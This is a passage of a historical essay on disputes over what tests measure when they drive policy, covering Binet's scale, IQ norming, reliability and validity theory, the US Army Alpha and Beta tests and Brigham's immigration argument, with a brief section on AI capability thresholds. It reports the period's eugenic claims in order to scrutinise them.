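# Disputes over what tests measure when tests drive policy, from army intelligence tests to AI capability thresholds

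## What a test score can show

A mental test is a fixed set of tasks that an examiner gives to many people under the same conditions to compare them. Psychologists produced the first widely used ones in the early twentieth century, and governments quickly adopted them. Officials have used the scores to screen immigrants, sort army recruits during the First World War, place schoolchildren and, in American courts, decide whether a state may execute a prisoner. Since 2023, companies and legislators have also attached consequences to tests of AI systems. Experts have disagreed throughout about what the scores mean, often while officials were already acting on them. Most of these disagreements concern a few ideas, nearly all of which appear, at least in rough form, in the first intelligence test that worked.

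### The Binet-Simon scale

In the early 1900s the psychologist Alfred Binet joined a Paris committee that wanted a way to find schoolchildren who needed special classes. Physicians already classified such children as idiots, imbeciles or morons, which were then clinical terms, but the philosopher Gökhan Akbay recounts in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* that the meanings of these words varied from one physician to the next. Binet and the physician Théodore Simon offered a common standard of thirty short tasks in rough order of difficulty. Binet (1905) described each task in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*. In the easiest, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. In harder tasks, the child had to tell chocolate from a block of white wood, explain how a fly differs from a butterfly, put five identical-looking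 boxes in order of weight, and work out what time it would be if the two hands of a clock changed places. The last task was to distinguish esteem from affection. The examination took twenty minutes at most.

Minton (1998) explains in *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level* that Francis Galton, the English pioneer of research on individual differences, had earlier tried to measure intelligence through the sharpness of the senses. Binet thought this was irrelevant. Helen Keller, for example, was blind and deaf but plainly very intelligent. Binet cared about judgment, and he designed several tasks to tempt children who lacked it into absurd replies.

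He compared each child with normal children and expressed the result as a number of years ahead or behind. A child who can do what the average six-year-old can do, and no more, has a mental age of six, whatever the child's actual age.

Binet told examiners using his scale to judge only the child's present state. He declined to say what had caused a child's backwardness or whether it was curable, and he made no forecast. He also denied that the scale was a measure in the strict sense, since nobody can lay intellectual qualities side by side as one does lengths. It ranked children, which he thought good enough "for the necessities of practice".

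Much of the 1905 paper describes how a test can give a wrong result. Inexperienced examiners talked too much and helped the child without noticing, or they recorded only the result and missed the reasons for it. Binet marked some failures with a letter: I for ignorance of a word or thing, R for resistance, T for timidity, D for distraction. He had met normal children of eight or nine who had never seen a butterfly, and ten-year-old Parisians who had never seen the Seine, so a child with sound judgment could still fail a question. He also distrusted parents, because a family that wanted free board and lodging in an institution might even teach a child to feign mental weakness.

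Akbay shows that Binet's revisions of 1908 and 1911 made the scale more mechanical, ranked normal children as well, and left the examiner less to interpret. By 1911 Binet and Simon were writing that the first in school are likely to be the first in life. It is therefore too simple to describe Binet as a cautious inventor betrayed by reckless followers, although he and Simon, unlike many of their American successors, did not believe that heredity fixed the result.

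### From mental age to IQ

Henry Goddard, who worked at a training school for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey, translated the scale into English. He had disbelieved in it until he found that its results matched his own staff's opinions of the children. Lewis Terman then adapted it for American use, and his version of 1916, the Stanford-Binet, turned mental age into a ratio:

IQ = (mental age ÷ chronological age) × 100

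A child of eight with a mental age of six has an IQ of 6 ÷ 8 × 100 = 75. A child of twelve who is also two years behind has an IQ of 83. The spread of scores, usually measured by the standard deviation, differed from one age to another. A child two standard deviations below the average had an IQ of 76 at age six, 81 at ten and 84 at fourteen. The formula made little sense for adults, because mental age stops rising while actual age keeps increasing.

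David Wechsler, a psychologist at Bellevue Hospital, dropped the ratio in his 1939 scale. He defined IQ by how many standard deviations a person scored above or below the average for their age group, and kept 100 as the average. He set a score of 90 at about two-thirds of a standard deviation below average, which makes one standard deviation close to 15 points, the figure now in common use. An IQ today therefore describes a person's position in a group, although the name still refers to a quotient.

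Norming converts raw scores into ranks or scaled scores by comparing them with the scores of a reference group, so the result depends on who is in that group. Terman's group was narrow. He and a colleague tested almost 2,300 children and analysed the results of 905, who came from a Californian school district of average social status. Most were white and middle-class, and Terman left out the foreign-born. He picked and rearranged tasks until the average child of each age scored 100. This selection also produced the familiar bell-shaped curve, and the psychologist Quinn McNemar pointed out in 1942 that tasks of different difficulty would have produced another curve. For the 1937 revision, Terman and Maud Merrill also removed tasks that they considered less fair to one sex, so the similar averages of boys and girls partly resulted from their choice of tasks. The scores are not arbitrary, but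 a score of 75 ranks a child only against the norming sample, and the comparison weakens the less the child resembles the children in it.

A cutoff is a score at which a person's treatment changes, for example from refusal to admission. Terman concluded in 1916 that intelligence varies continuously, with no line between the bright and the dull, yet he defined an adult with a mental age of 11, or an IQ of 68, as feeble-minded. Since the distribution has no gap, the choice of one score over another three points higher has to rest on something else, such as the number of places in a special class or the harm a mistake would do.

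### The chain of inference

Suppose a ten-year-old boy scores 73 on a test and his school moves him to a special class. Moving him on the basis of his answers requires four separate inferences, each of which needs different evidence.

| Inference | What the school concludes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| From answers to score | He scored 73 and would score about the same next week | Repeat testings; agreement between examiners |
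| From score to construct | His general intelligence is well below that of most boys of ten | Agreement with other signs of intelligence; checks that fright or poor command of the language does not explain the score |
| From construct to prediction | He will fall behind in an ordinary class | School results of earlier children with similar scores |
| From prediction to policy | He should go to the special class | Progress of similar children who moved and who stayed; costs to the boy, his family and the school |

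A construct is the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure, as distinct from the score. The term became standard after Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, examined how a psychologist could justify inferring the construct from the score. They warned that when a prediction fails, any step in the reasoning behind it may be at fault. It matters at least as much for policy that evidence for one step does not establish the others. For example, excellent evidence that a boy who scored 73 would get the same score again does not show that a special class would help him.

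### Reliability and the error in a score

Reliability is how consistent scores would be if the same people took the test again. Testers usually state it as a correlation, a number that is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. They may compare scores from two sittings, two equivalent versions of the test, or two halves of one version.

The standard error of measurement puts the same information into points. It is the typical distance between an observed score and the score a person would average over many testings. OnlineStatBook's *Standard Error of Measurement* gives the usual formula:

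standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

An IQ test with a standard deviation of 15 and a high reliability of 0.95 has a standard error of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. If errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, which is 6.6 points here. The 95% band around the boy's score of 73 therefore runs from roughly 66 to 80. With a reliability of 0.80, the standard error would be 6.7 points and the band would run from 60 to 86.

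This is serious near a cutoff. If the cutoff is 70 and the boy's average over many testings is 73, he would still score 70 or below nearly one time in five. American courts later had to decide what to do about people in this position.

The formula covers only random error. If the boy hardly speaks the language of the test, he will score low today and again next week, and the reliability will look excellent even if both scores misrepresent him.

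### From score to construct

Validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Testers long judged it by how closely scores matched an outside criterion, such as school grades or a supervisor's rating. Cronbach and Meehl objected that the criterion may be no better than the test. They imagined a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid and admits when questioned that the deciding factor was seeing the patient straighten a desk blotter.

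Their alternative was to treat the meaning of a score as a scientific hypothesis. "One does not validate a test," they wrote, "but only a principle for making inferences." In one of their invented examples, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an examination. If the tester wants only to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. If he says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, he must also address rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. He finds that high scorers strike their fraternity brothers as tense (a correlation of 0.45) and score high on an established anxiety scale (0.68). The test is barely related to social class or career aims, though a test of ambition should be related to both. Such evidence builds up gradually, and a new finding can undo it.

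Cronbach and Meehl considered the Binet scale a success. Psychologists had first valued it because its scores agreed with teachers' judgments, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl were prepared to trust the score over the teachers. If three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, the two psychologists would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgment or holding back the child's work. People had likewise first checked the thermometer against their sense of warmth, and later trusted it over that sense.

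Akbay uses the same comparison but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that thermometers improved together with a theory of heat, whereas intelligence testers had no comparable theory and reasoned in a circle. Terman and Merrill judged their 1937 revision by its agreement with the 1916 version. Wechsler complained about this kind of reasoning, then relied on the same criteria. The charge seems fair as a description of the early evidence. It would be much weaker if scores predicted outcomes that depended neither on schooling nor on earlier tests, but such outcomes are hard to find. Occupational status depends heavily on education, and Akbay, admittedly a severe critic of the field, puts the correlation with job performance at only about 0.2, which means that scores account for about 4% of the variation in performance between workers.

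In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, names two ways a score can misrepresent its construct. The test may leave out part of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation, or it may also measure something outside the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. Hard reading passages in a test of science knowledge lower poor readers' scores below what they know, while a passage that some pupils happen to have read before raises their scores above what they know. Binet's children who had never seen a butterfly are an early example of construct-irrelevant variance. Cronbach and Meehl noted that if coaching improves pupils' thinking in school as well as their scores, the higher scores reflect a real gain, but if it improves only their test-taking, the test is a poor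 measure of intellectual functioning.

### Whether consequences belong to validity

Messick went further and included the social consequences of testing in validity. He held that harm to a group counts against a score's validity only when it comes from a flaw in the measurement, as when pupils lose places because the test required irrelevant reading skill. If they lose places because the test correctly showed what they did not know, the problem is one of social policy. Someone has to investigate the consequences to find out which it is.

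Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, regards this as a central confusion in the field. He treats what a score means and whether anyone should act on it as separate questions, and argues that evidence on one cannot make up for a lack of evidence on the other. Proof that a biology examination covers the biology curriculum does not establish that a school should withhold diplomas from those who fail. Nor would a rise in the dropout rate show that the examination tests something other than biology. He adds that nobody has produced the single combined judgment of meaning and use that Messick called for.

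Cizek allows exceptions. In one experiment, women packed golf balls from an assembly line faster than men because the line stood so close to the workers that longer arms got in the way. The men's higher failure rate showed that the test of packing speed was also measuring arm length. Cizek considers such cases rare. That view is open to doubt where a test has large effects on people, since an unexpected pattern of failures may be the first sign that something is wrong with the test.

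Professional bodies still define validity by both the meaning and the use of test scores. The American Educational Research Association and two partner organisations publish the main American guidance, the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014). It defines validity as the degree of support for "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends this wording as expressing a single idea. The argument continues, and Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, observes that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate.

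Michael Kane, also of the Educational Testing Service, offers the most practical approach. He asks those who propose a test to write out every step from the answers to the decision, and then to test the weakest assumptions. Anyone who evaluates a use of the test must evaluate the consequences of that use, and bad ones can be enough to rule it out. The interpretation of the scores may still be sound, but a sound interpretation does not make a use sound. Kane and Cizek agree on this last point, whatever each means by validity. The definition still matters in practice, because if consequences count as part of validity, the people who vouch for a test have to study them. Otherwise the duty falls to someone else, and possibly nobody has taken it on.

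### Tests of AI systems

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as whether it can find flaws in software or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards or another response. The nearest equivalent in the testing of people is the cutoff, which is a number on a particular test, whereas a capability threshold often describes the ability itself in words, such as being able to give substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. A company applying a threshold has to argue from the system's answers to a score, from the score to the ability, and from the ability to real-world danger before it can say which safeguards are required.

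## Early government testing at Ellis Island and in the US Army, 1912 to 1919

### Goddard's study at Ellis Island

Before the First World War, American officials refused entry to immigrants whose physical or mental defects seemed likely to make them a public charge. In 1914 they turned away 6,537 people for such defects, including 1,247 for mental defects, according to *US Faces Great Eugenic Problem* (*Journal of Heredity*, 1917). At the port of New York, passengers without cabins went to Ellis Island for inspection. In *Mental Examination of Immigrants*, Mullan (1917) put the average stay there at two or three hours, during which officials had to check a person's body, mind and legal right to enter.

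Henry Goddard, who had translated the Binet-Simon scale, wanted to show that a test could sort the doubtful cases. In 1913 several of his Vineland staff spent two and a half months at Ellis Island. The Survey's *Two Immigrants Out Of Five Feebleminded* (1917), a magazine summary published alongside Goddard's own report, describes how they chose their subjects. Government physicians first removed everyone they recognised as mentally defective from the line. Goddard's staff then removed those who were obviously intelligent and tested some of the people who remained, usually through interpreters.

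All 178 subjects had travelled in steerage, the cheapest class. On the Binet-Simon scale, 79% of the Italians, 80% of the Hungarians, 83% of the Jews and 87% of the Russians scored as feeble-minded. The groups were small. There were only 22 Hungarians, and the figure for Jews apparently represents 25 people out of 30.

These percentages cannot describe immigrants in general, because Goddard's staff had already set aside the people most likely to pass. If they had set aside nine passengers in ten as obviously normal, a failure rate of 80% among the rest would have been only 8% of all passengers. Goddard wrote that his study "makes no attempt to determine the percentage of feeble-minded among immigrants in general", or even in the four groups. Yet he also supposed, without testing the passengers his staff had set aside, that the true figures for steerage passengers would be only a little lower.

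Goddard found the results hard to accept, though he held that nobody should discard a scientific result because it looked absurd. He made an easier scale from the questions that at least 75% of the immigrants had passed, and about 40% still failed it. He thought this standard too low for future Americans. He was shocked that 60% of one group, when asked what a table or a horse was, named only its use, such as "to ride". A passenger answering an interpreter may have seen no reason to say more.

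The original scale also exaggerated feeble-mindedness among adults of every origin. In *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (1983), the Harvard psychologists Snyderman and Herrnstein cite Terman's 1916 estimate that about half of the adults who scored as low normal on his test would have scored as feeble-minded on Goddard's. Other testers found the same problem in American prisons. Sutherland (1931), in *Social Attitudes*, describes a 1917 report on 100 delinquents in the Columbus workhouse that found 19% to 50% of them feeble-minded, depending on which of twelve standards the examiner used. Among 100 women at Bedford, nine methods then in general use classified from 34% to 100% as feeble-minded.

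Goddard was more careful about the causes of the low scores than his reputation suggests. He thought it "far more probable" that the immigrants' condition came from environment than from heredity. He argued that their surroundings had been poor enough to explain the result. He also argued that if the condition were hereditary, the number of feeble-minded Americans of foreign ancestry should have risen noticeably, because similar immigrants had been arriving for twenty years, but it had not.

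Goddard's work had effects despite his caution. Deportations for feeble-mindedness rose by about 350% in 1913 and 570% in 1914, compared with the five years before, and The Survey partly credits the Vineland experiment with impressing the problem on the physicians. Two years later, Goddard's school looked for fifty of the immigrants to see how they were doing. It found two and heard from three more, all apparently doing well. Goddard replied, correctly, that so few cases could not contradict his standard, but he also had no evidence that the scores predicted anything about life in America.

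Later writers, including the psychologist Leon Kamin in 1974, repeated the four percentages without mentioning how Goddard had selected the immigrants he tested. Peter Medawar, a Nobel laureate in medicine, cited the numbers in 1979 as an example of extreme folly. James Fallows wrote in the *Atlantic* in 1980 that Goddard had "scientifically proved" them, and misstated the Hungarians' 80% as 90%. A 1982 textbook presented them as results for the "great mass of average immigrants". Snyderman and Herrnstein, who collected these examples, object that critics used the figures to condemn a whole profession as prejudiced. The objection is fair, although Goddard encouraged some of the misreading by remarking that the figures needed only a small reduction.

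### Alpha, Beta and the individual examinations

When the United States entered the war in April 1917, Robert Yerkes, a Harvard psychologist who mainly studied animals, was president of the American Psychological Association. He set up a dozen committees to find work for psychologists. Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War* recounts that Goddard and Terman both joined his committee on the examination of recruits. Its members worked at Vineland between May and July, according to a passage by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould in New Learning Online's *Yerkes' Army Intelligence Tests*. They soon decided that examining recruits one at a time, as Binet had examined children, would take far too long, so they needed tests that a roomful of men could take together.

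*Measuring the Mental Strength of an Army* (Yerkes, 1918) lists four purposes for the tests: removing mentally defective men, balancing the strength of units, helping personnel officers place recruits, and finding candidates for special responsibility or officer training. In autumn 1917, forty psychologists ran a trial in four camps and examined nearly 100,000 men. The Secretary of War approved testing for the whole army in January 1918. By 1 July, examiners were working in 28 camps and had tested 600,000 men, and by early 1919 the total had passed 1.7 million.

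Men who could read English took a test called Alpha. The examples below come from *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), in which Carl Brigham, a psychologist who had helped prepare the army tests, reprinted one of Alpha's five versions in full.

| Alpha test | Example | Items and time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Oral directions | Write a 2 in the second circle and a cross in the third | 12 items, 5 to 25 seconds each |
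| Arithmetic | How many pencils can you buy for 60 cents at two for 5 cents? | 20 in 5 minutes |
| Practical judgment | Why do soldiers wear wrist watches rather than pocket watches? | 16 in 1½ minutes |
| Synonym-antonym | Do "vestige" and "trace" mean the same or the opposite? | 40 in 1½ minutes |
| Disarranged sentences | Put "trees in nests build birds" in order: true or false? | 24 in 2 minutes |
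| Number series | Continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 20 in 3 minutes |
| Analogies | Shoe is to foot as hat is to kitten, head, knife or penny? | 40 in 3 minutes |
| Information | Is Crisco a patent medicine, disinfectant, toothpaste or food product? | 40 in 4 minutes |

Examiners added up the points, to a maximum of 212, and converted the total into a grade of A, B, C+, C, C−, D or D−. A man who got 65% of the items right received an A, and 50% was enough for a B. One examiner could test 200 men at a time.

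Beta was for everyone else and required no English. An examiner on a platform mimed each task, and a silent demonstrator then did it on a blackboard, sometimes making a deliberate mistake so that the examiner could shake his head. Orderlies walked among the men, saying only phrases such as "Do it", "Good" and "Hurry up". The seven tasks were to trace a path through mazes, count cubes in a drawing, continue patterns of X's and O's, replace digits with symbols from a key, mark whether two long numbers matched, draw the missing part of a picture, and show how given shapes fit into a square. The pictures included a pig without a tail and a phonograph without a horn. Each task lasted between 1¾ and 3 minutes, and the maximum score was 118.

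Camps used different rules to decide whether a man took Alpha or Beta. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports that examiners usually asked whether he could read a newspaper and write a letter home, though some camps also required a certain number of years at school. About 8% of the men who took Alpha scored so low that they were supposed to take Beta next, and a psychologist was supposed to test anyone who failed Beta individually, using the Stanford-Binet or a set of practical puzzles. Camps often lacked the rooms and staff for this. Some men who needed a second test never got one, so their grade came from a test that did not suit them. Between April 1918 and the end of January 1919, 483,469 men took Beta.

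### What the army did with the grades

For most recruits the grade changed little. The army discharged about 0.5% of those tested, sent another 0.6% to service units that mainly did manual labour, and sent 0.6% to battalions meant to bring weak recruits up to standard. Warne and colleagues stress that the army removed nobody for his score alone, since a psychiatrist also had to examine the man. A low grade could prevent promotion, though a high one was not enough to earn it. Some commanders ignored the grades, and others used them to spread the ablest and weakest men evenly across units.

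Officers' opinions of the tests are harder to establish. The psychologists' official report printed letters from camp commanders, all of whom called the results valuable. At Camp Hancock in Georgia, 13 of 14 officers were favourable. But some commanders had obstructed the examiners, and the army dropped the programme soon after the war. Behavioral Scientist attributes that decision to a lack of enthusiasm, and contrasts it with the army's treatment of another psychologist, Walter Dill Scott, who received a medal for his work on scales for choosing officers. The decision to drop the programme is probably better evidence of the army's opinion than the letters are, although the end of the draft would have left the examiners with much less to do in any case.

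The grades did have some predictive value. In the officers' training camps, about nine in ten candidates with an A or B received commissions, whereas more than half of those below C+ failed. Sixty company commanders each named their ten best and ten poorest privates, and the best had clearly higher grades. This supports the third step of the chain described earlier, from the construct to a prediction, but only for predicting whether a man would do well in the American army of 1918.

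### Faults in the scores

The scores still had serious defects. The Stanford professor Percy Davidson pointed out in 1923 that zero was the most common score on six of Alpha's eight tests, sometimes two or three times as common as any other. Brigham reports that in a special group of 1,047 men who were born in English-speaking countries and took both Alpha and Beta, 244 scored zero on number series and 284 scored zero on analogies. On the synonym test, 393 scored zero or one, partly because examiners subtracted wrong answers from right ones, so a man who guessed throughout would score about zero.

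A test on which a quarter of the men score zero cannot rank those men. A zero might also mean that a man could not read, had not understood the instructions or could not do the problems. The army psychologists knew this, so they wanted individual examinations for the lowest scorers. Some parts of Beta had the opposite problem, and Brigham thought the maze and cube tests were too easy.

Many people at the time objected instead to the time limits, but this complaint was weaker. The army had given one group of men twice the usual time for Alpha. They got more answers right, but their ranking hardly changed. Single-time and double-time totals correlated at 0.967, so slow and careful men were not losing many places to quick ones.

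The testing rooms were often poor. The army had refused to pay for special buildings, so examiners used mess halls, storerooms and hospital wards, and some men wrote while sitting on the floor. The one critical officer at Camp Hancock complained that men at the back could not hear the instructions. Critics also doubted that the recruits had tried their best, but nobody had recorded how the men felt. Men who took Alpha learned that the scores would affect their assignments, while those who took Beta received no explanation and so had less reason to make an effort. However, one former examiner, writing more than forty years later, remembered an "intense effort" by men who had never held a pencil.

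Schooling was a larger problem. Among 653 men of the special group, the combined army score correlated 0.75 with the school grade they had reached. The psychologists answered that able boys stay in school longer, and that 660 officers who had never gone past the eighth grade scored slightly higher on Alpha than 13,943 recruits who had. This comparison shows that Alpha measured something besides schooling, but not how much of the difference between any two recruits came from schooling. The army had also picked those officers for their ability.

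Scores also rose with the time an immigrant had spent in the United States. Army statisticians converted all results to a common scale from 0 to 25 to compare men who had taken different tests.

| Years in the United States | Average score | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 11.41 | 3,576 |
| 6 to 10 | 11.74 | 4,287 |
| 11 to 15 | 12.47 | 1,897 |
| 16 to 20 | 13.55 | 771 |
| Over 20 | 13.82 | 764 |
| Native-born | 13.77 | 81,465 |

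Newly arrived immigrants scored 2.36 points below native-born men, most of a standard deviation, but immigrants who had lived in America for twenty years scored about as well as the native-born. If the score measured a fixed inborn trait, living in America should not have raised it. The army's report suggested that long-settled men were more at ease with the examination, or that abler immigrants had stayed while others went home, but it left the question open. Brigham later concluded instead that the newer immigrants were less intelligent.

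### The "mental age" of thirteen

The army's best-known result was that the average American had a mental age of about thirteen. Some men had taken both the army tests and the Stanford-Binet, so statisticians could work out which Stanford-Binet mental age corresponded to each army score. They converted the scores of about 94,000 white draftees this way and got an average mental age of 13.1, whereas Terman had put the average adult at 16. Goddard used the word "moron" for adults with a mental age of up to twelve, and by that definition about half of the recruits were in or below the "moron" category.

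In a book on the decline of civilisation, the writer Lothrop Stoddard put the average mental age of American adults at about fourteen. The journalist Lippmann (1922), in *The Mental Age Of Americans*, replied that this was as silly as saying that the average mile was three-quarters of a mile long, since the average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult. The mistake was in Terman's adult standard of 16, which rested on a small and odd group of people: 30 businessmen, 150 unemployed migrants, 150 adolescent delinquents and 50 high-school students. The nearly 94,000 draftees were a far better guide to what adults could do, whatever the faults of the tests they took.

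Lippmann slightly overstated his case, because an average adult can get the same score as an average thirteen-year-old if people stop improving on such tasks at about that age. Edwin Boring, one of the army psychologists, thought they stopped at about fourteen. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), he compared this with height, noting that Americans stop growing at about twenty and nobody laments that they are a nation of twenty-year-olds. Adults keep gaining skill and knowledge that the tests missed, and some competent army surgeons had scored low. Even Brigham, who trusted the army data far more than Lippmann did, called "mental age" "bad scientific slang for a total score" and blamed publicists for drawing vicious conclusions from it.

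### Gould's attack on Beta and the 2019 retest

Gould did the most damage to Beta's reputation. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) he argued that its pictures assumed knowledge of American life, its instructions left illiterate and foreign men confused or terrified, its time limits were absurd, and it was "ludicrous" to think it measured intelligence. He gave Beta to 53 of his Harvard students. Although 31 earned an A and 16 a B, fewer than half finished the cube, digit-symbol or number-checking tests.

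Warne and colleagues checked the army's records and found that Gould had misreported several things. He attributed the Camp Hancock complaint to the chief tester, but it came from the only one of the fourteen officers who had an unfavourable view. He described many of the men who took Beta as recent immigrants, but Warne and colleagues estimate that 60% to 65% were not immigrants and only 10% to 12% had arrived within the previous five years. Gould wrote that vast numbers of men scored zero, but only 4% got fewer than 10 points in total. The army had also tried longer time limits and shortened them because too many men were doing too well.

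They then gave Beta to students in an introductory psychology course at an open-enrolment university in Utah, and analysed the results of the 205 who completed every test. They had expected these students to do at least as well as Gould's, but the students did worse, with 14% earning an A, 32% a B and 54% a C. Finishing rates were higher than Gould's on some tests and lower on others, which persuaded the researchers that Gould had given the test honestly. Total scores correlated 0.38 with the students' marks on the ACT, a college admissions test, and 0.14 with their college grades. Warne and colleagues concluded that Beta had measured intelligence in 1918 and still did to some extent.

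The modern results support only a weaker conclusion. A correlation of 0.14 means that the scores account for about 2% of the variation in grades, and the students reported their own grades and ACT marks. The reliability of the total score, estimated from how well its parts agreed, was only 0.49. With a standard deviation of about 10 points, that gives a standard error of about 7, so a student's average over many testings could be 14 points above or below their score on one testing. College students differ less in ability than draftees did, which lowers both the correlation and the reliability. Warne and colleagues acknowledge that they began with a favourable view of the army psychologists and a poor view of Gould's book, and they registered their analysis plan before running it to limit the effect of those views.

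The records from 1918 are stronger evidence. Beta scores correlated 0.73 with the Stanford-Binet and 0.81 with Alpha. They also correlated with officers' ratings. These correlations make it hard to maintain Gould's claim that Beta measured nothing worth calling intelligence, unless one also rejects the other tests, as Akbay largely does.

Testing students who have spent twelve years in American schools cannot show whether Beta was fair to men who had never taken a test. Warne and colleagues tried to answer part of this question statistically. They reasoned that if unfamiliar written numerals had distorted the scores, the three tests that used numerals should have formed a group apart from the other four. In two samples of wartime recruits, the three tests did not form a separate group. But a man who was frightened, or who had never held a pencil, would have done worse on all seven tests,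 and this check could not have detected that.

Warne and colleagues' best evidence on this point compares men with equal schooling. Among white draftees who had left school after the fourth grade, the foreign-born scored slightly higher than the native-born, and among those with eight grades of schooling, they scored only 1.9 points lower. Foreign birth alone therefore made little difference to a man's Beta score, but lack of schooling may have lowered it considerably, and Beta was the test for men with little schooling. Warne and colleagues also accept that the uneven sorting of men between Alpha and Beta makes comparisons across camps, or between the two tests, unreliable at best.

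## The army scores and the Immigration Act of 1924

In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), Brigham, by then an assistant professor at Princeton, ranked immigrant groups by the army scores of 12,492 foreign-born recruits. Some had taken Alpha and others Beta, which made the comparison hard to defend. He concluded that immigration was lowering the country's intelligence. Charles W. Gould, a writer who argued for "pure-bred races", had suggested and sponsored the project. Robert Yerkes, who had led the army's testing, wrote a foreword praising the book as a service "above all to our law-makers".

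A year later Congress passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which sharply cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Many later writers have treated the book as a cause of the law, but historians disagree about whether the scores influenced Congress. Psychologists attacked Brigham's reasoning at the time, and he eventually withdrew it.

### Brigham's argument

Brigham reasoned in six steps:

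1. The army tests measured inborn intelligence.
2. Immigrants scored lower on average than native-born men, and the most recent arrivals scored lowest.
3. Neither poor English nor the departure of less able immigrants explains this pattern, so recent arrivals were innately less intelligent than earlier ones.
4. The main reason was a shift in immigration from the "Nordic" race of northern Europe to the "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" races of the east and south.
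5. These groups would intermarry with the existing population and lower its intelligence.
6. Congress should therefore make immigration restrictive and highly selective.

### Whether the tests measured inborn intelligence

Brigham's main evidence was a comparison he called "crucial", in which the army found that officers with little schooling slightly outscored recruits with more of it. Snyderman and Herrnstein, who collected the published replies to the book, report that William Bagley answered in 1924 that the tests might measure native ability among men with similar schooling. Among men whose schooling differed as widely as the recruits' did, he argued, they mostly measured educational opportunity. American recruits scored higher if they came from states with efficient schools, and foreign-born recruits scored higher if more of the children in their home countries were enrolled in school.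 Neither correlation proves that schools raised the scores, since abler populations may also demand better schools, but Brigham's comparison could not rule out that they did. A. J. Snow of Northwestern University accepted that the tests measured intelligence, but saw too little evidence that it was native.

Brigham also thought that comparing groups was safer than comparing individuals, because errors would even out. He expected examiners to misclassify the same percentage of recruits born in Russia as of recruits born in Sweden. Random errors do even out, but averaging does not correct the error if one group is less used to printed tests or less able to follow the instructions. Testing more men from that group only makes the wrong average look more certain.

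Brigham knew that his critics wanted to compare races only where their educational opportunities were as nearly equal as possible, as the psychologist T. R. Garth had proposed in 1921. He rejected the idea as unsound, arguing that a race's schools were part of its own heritage and that people who had fallen behind in the struggle to adjust to their civilisation mostly had an inferior hereditary endowment. This argument assumed the hereditary inferiority that he was supposed to be proving.

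### Scores that rose with years in America

Brigham considered three explanations for why immigrants who had lived in America longer scored higher on average: the less able immigrants had gone home, the tests had underrated newcomers, or each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the one before.

He was right that departures could not explain the whole rise. Roughly a third of immigrants returned to Europe, including some successful ones. Newcomers averaged 11.41, while men with over twenty years' residence averaged 13.82. For departures alone to account for that difference, the third who left would have had to average about 6.6, and fewer than one newcomer in twenty scored below that.

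He dealt with the second explanation less convincingly. He wrote that "we must assume that we are measuring native or inborn intelligence", so that a rise from any other cause would be an error in the tests. He admitted that he could not control for immigrants' growing familiarity with American ways, including tests. If the tests did contain something "typically American", he added, so much the better, because inability to respond to it was "obviously an undesirable trait". Here he replaced inborn intelligence with familiarity with America, which an immigrant can acquire in a few years and which his American-born children would not lack. The anthropologist Herskovits set out both readings of the rising scores in *Brains and the immigrant*, published in *The Nation*. He argued that an immigrant bewildered by American life may still be perfectly able to learn his way about in it.

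The data also could not separate the remaining explanations. The army tested all these men within about two years, so those who had lived in America longer had also arrived earlier. If scores rose with years of residence, they therefore fell with later dates of arrival. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have had to retest the same immigrants after several years, or test each wave soon after it landed.

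The men's ages offer a clue. Brigham mentions that the draft had an upper age limit of 31 and that some men with over twenty years' residence would have come as children, but under that limit all of them must have. Men with sixteen to twenty years' residence had arrived by the age of fifteen. Both groups had arrived young enough to attend American schools, and both scored about as well as native-born Americans. The largest difference between neighbouring groups, 1.08 points, was between men with sixteen to twenty years' residence and men with eleven to fifteen, some of whom had arrived as adults.

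Immigration statistics also fit Brigham's explanation badly. From 1887–1897 to 1898–1902, the combined share of immigrants from England and Germany fell from about 30% to 7%, while the share from Austria, Russia and Italy rose from 36% to 67%. Yet the average scores of immigrants who arrived in those two periods differed by only 0.27. The drop of 1.08 came in the next period, when the countries of origin hardly changed. Brigham noted this mismatch himself in a chart caption.

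He concluded that the immigrants from each country must also have become less able over time. He could not check this directly, because the army had not published scores by both country and length of residence, and he thought that dividing the smaller national groups further would make the figures worthless. Kimball Young, a social psychologist who was not hostile to hereditarian views, objected in *Science* that researchers on immigration had found no evidence of so large a change in the immigrants' origins, economic status or intellectual class. JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters* reports that the anthropologist Franz Boas also attacked the claim that Italians who had come twenty years earlier were much superior to recent ones.

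### The comparison of Alpha with Beta

To rule out language as the explanation, Brigham compared the two group tests. Alpha required English and, indirectly, schooling, but he held that Beta required neither. He reasoned that if immigrants' scores rose because they learned English and went to school, the rise should appear only in Alpha. He found about the same rise in both.

| Years in the United States | Share who took Alpha | Average score from Alpha | Average score from Beta |
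|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 19% | 13.46 | 11.11 |
| 6 to 10 | 26% | 13.57 | 11.29 |
| 11 to 15 | 41% | 13.91 | 11.62 |
| 16 to 20 | 66% | 14.31 | 12.22 |
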